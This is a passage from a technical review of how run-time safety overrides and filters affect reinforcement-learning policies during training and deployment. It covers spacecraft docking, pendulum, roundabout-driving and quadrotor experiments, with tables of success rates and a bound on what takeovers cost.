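Earlier evidence was less favourable. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 policies, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, override, learning algorithm and training method. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 m from its target and had to arrive at no more than 0.2 m/s. The override enforced a speed limit that decreased as the spacecraft approached, so a violation meant exceeding that limit, not necessarily crashing.

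Some overrides switched to a backup controller, while others adjusted the policy's action. Each type came in two versions, one with a safe set defined in advance and one that simulated the backup at every step. Hamilton and colleagues tested each trained policy 100 times with the override on and 100 times with it off. The table gives success rates for two-dimensional docking with the switching overrides. The learning algorithm was PPO, which learns only from runs of its current policy.

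| Training method | Safe set defined in advance: on | off | Simulated backup: on | off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override, no penalty | 59.6% | 47.4% | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| No override, penalty for speeding | 67.2% | 68.3% | 91.0% | 92.7% |
| Override, no penalty | 85.3% | 83.2% | 92.0% | 34.1% |
| Override, penalty for each takeover | 88.2% | 89.2% | 73.1% | 46.0% |
| Override, learning from the corrected action | 0% | 0% | 2.3% | 0% |

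Chance explains some of these differences. The policies in the top two rows trained without an override, so their results with it off should not depend on which override was added later. Yet those results differ by 21 and 24 percentage points between the two halves of the table. The comparison between "on" and "off" is more reliable because it uses the same policies.

By that comparison, some policies had come to depend on the override. For policies trained with the simulated backup and no penalty, success fell from 92.0% to 34.1% when the override was off. The clearest case on the pendulum was a PPO policy trained on corrected actions, which kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the override but for an average of 65 without it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with an override always carries a risk of dependence, and that the random seed partly determines whether dependence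 develops.

Learning from the corrected action worked worst in docking. This method replaces the policy's proposed action in the training record with the one the override carried out. Hamilton and colleagues think this kept the policy from exploring alternatives.

They consider training without an override, but with a penalty for speeding, most effective. If the machine must also be safe during training, they recommend an override with a penalty for each takeover. They found that switching overrides with a predefined safe set work best for training, because they take over only at the last moment and leave the policy more room to explore.

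### Why dependence does not contradict the theorem

Hamilton and colleagues rank training methods by how well the policy performs with the override off. Oh and colleagues' theorem covers performance with the override on, and *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) also judges a policy by its final performance with the filter in place. Testing with the override on is more relevant for a machine that will always run with it.

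A policy can be optimal with a filter and disastrous without it. If the robot's best move beside the shaft were left, a policy that proposed "forward" would earn the same reward as one that proposed "left", because the filter would change "forward" to "left". The reward therefore wouldn't favour the policy that is safe without the filter. If the filter failed, the policy that proposed "forward" would send the robot down the shaft.

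A penalty for each takeover breaks this tie. With a perfect filter, it does not lower the best achievable return, because the policy can avoid the penalty by proposing the safe action itself. With an over-cautious filter, the penalty does not lower the best return achievable with the actions the filter accepts.

Krasowski and colleagues tested such a penalty on a simulated quadrotor with five learning algorithms and ten seeds each. Training with the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions of the methods they compared. On average, the penalised policies also did better than policies trained with no filter. In Hamilton and colleagues' experiment, the penalty did not always prevent dependence, as the drop from 73.1% to 46.0% in the table shows, but they did not test larger penalties.

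### Repairing a policy after takeovers

Some policies are already trained before anyone adds an override. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, use the record of takeovers to retrain such a policy so that it needs fewer. They do not need the original training data or reward. (Neural Simplex also retrains after takeovers, but it needs a reward for each rejected action.)

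The simpler method runs the policy with the override, then trains the policy to imitate the machine's behavior, including the override's corrections. It repeats this until the override no longer takes over. The drawback is that the policy also copies the override's caution. The second method, *minimally deviating repair*, takes the safe runs this produces and adjusts them to match what the original policy would have done as closely as the safety rule allows. The policy then learns from the adjusted runs.

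In one test, an underpowered car had to climb a hill and arrive slowly. The original policy took 83.8 steps on average but arrived too fast. Simple repair raised the average to 89.3 steps, while minimally deviating repair took 84.9 and needed no takeovers. Copying the override, rather than the safety rule itself, therefore caused most of the delay under simple repair.

The other test put a simulated car on a roundabout with a patch of ice. The car was supposed to hold 8 m/s and, if it left its lane, to return within five seconds.

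| On the icy roundabout | Average speed | Lowest speed | Average distance from lane centre | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 8.0 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 1.7 m | 12.6 s |
| Original policy with override | 7.1 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.81 m | 13.6 s |
| Simple repair | 7.5 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 1.1 m | 13.2 s |
| Minimally deviating repair | 7.9 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 0.63 m | 12.4 s |

Only the original policy without the override broke the safety rule. Minimally deviating repair was faster than the override and kept the car closer to the centre of the lane. When Zhou and colleagues removed the ice, the policy produced by simple repair still steered inwards where the ice had been and briefly crossed the inner lane boundary. The policy produced by minimally deviating repair stayed in its lane.

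Repair also saves computation. The override took an average of 0.39 s to find a safe action, although the car needed a new command every 0.03 s. In a real car, the action would have arrived about 13 steps late. The repaired network needed 0.0003 s.

Zhou and colleagues also prove a limit on what takeovers can cost when the original policy was the best for its task. If a run has H steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, then

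extra cost ≤ ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2

where ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities of at least one, two and three takeovers in a run. With 100 steps, a single takeover in 10% of runs adds at most 10 to the average cost. If 2% of runs have three or more, the last term alone is 99, nearly the highest cost a run can have. The formula is a reason to worry about repeated takeovers, but it is too loose to predict their effect.

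A repaired policy still needs its override. Zhou and colleagues collected ten runs on the roundabout in each round of repair. Even if none of the ten needed a takeover, the rule of thumb for failure-free tests would support only the claim that fewer than about 30% of runs would need one.

### When an override improves performance

An override can also raise performance by letting the policy practise bolder behaviour. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies to choose both a command and how long to hold it before the next update. Longer intervals save sensing, computation and communication, but a machine that waits too long may fall over. If the software predicts that the machine will tilt too far, the override substitutes a standard linear controller and the shortest interval. The policy loses 100 points for each takeover.

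The table shows the mean interval between updates, averaged over three training seeds. The last column is for policies with an adjustable penalty for predicted violations but no override.

| | Override and penalty | Neither | Adjustable penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s | 0.304 s |
| Cart-pole | 0.308 s | 0.167 s | 0.149 s |
| Quadrotor | 0.281 s | 0.222 s | 0.188 s |

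Removing the override and its penalty shortened the intervals on all three machines and let the cart and the quadrotor drift two to three times as far from their targets. Because Haroon and colleagues removed both together, we cannot tell from this comparison alone which one mattered. The last column suggests that it was mainly the override, since using the penalty alone did little better than using neither on the pendulum and did worse on the other two machines. On the robot dog, too, the single policy with a collision penalty did worse than a switching system.

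The finished policies triggered the override in fewer than 2% of steps, so most of the override's benefit probably came from its use in training. A policy can try a long interval, learn from the takeover that it went too far, and continue the run, whereas without an override the machine may fall and end the run.

The figures come only from the best version of each policy saved during training. By the end of training, the cart-pole policy's interval with the override had dropped to 0.150 s, shorter than that of the best version without it. On a more complex quadrotor that moved in three dimensions, removing the override barely changed the interval (0.310 s without it, 0.302 s with it) but roughly doubled the tilting.

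Haroon and colleagues found that PPO learned poorly with their override, while algorithms that learn from stored experience did well. Hamilton and colleagues had found the opposite, but their stored-experience algorithm, SAC, rarely docked the spacecraft, partly because the designers had chosen the rewards with PPO in mind. Which algorithm works best seems to depend more on the task and its rewards than on the override.

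### Using a different filter from the one in training

Adding an override to a trained policy can be harmless if the policy already acts safely and the override allows most actions. Hamilton and colleagues added four kinds of override to PPO policies for three-dimensional docking, which had been trained without an override and with only a penalty for speeding. Three of the overrides changed the success rate by less than two percentage points. The fourth, which simulated the backup controller and adjusted the policy's action, reduced it from 79.6% to 3.4%.

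That override intervened at every step, so the policy never had control. Training with it did not help, and the resulting policies succeeded in only 2.9% of runs. Engineers can detect this fault before training by checking how often the override rejects ordinary, safe actions.

Even a reasonable filter can cause trouble if the policy learned with a different one. Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of 100 steps, and the over-cautious filter stops it whenever it tries to enter the narrow passage.

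| Filter in training | Filter in use | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Perfect | −10 |
| Over-cautious | Over-cautious | −16 |
| Over-cautious | Perfect | −16 |
| Perfect | Over-cautious | −100 |

In the last row, the robot heads for the short route, as it learned to do, and repeatedly proposes a move that the new filter rejects, until time runs out. It stays safe but never arrives, whereas a policy trained with that filter would have arrived in 16 steps. In the third row, the new filter permits the short route, but the policy never learned to use it. Engineers who tighten or relax a filter therefore need to retrain the policy, or at least test it again.

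A change in the machine can also leave the policy and override poorly matched. Haroon and colleagues made the cart-pole 30% lighter without changing either one. The override then acted in 13.9% of steps, up from almost none, and the mean interval fell by 37% to 0.201 s, though every run finished safely. Training with masses that varied by up to 40% removed this sensitivity and barely reduced performance at the normal mass.
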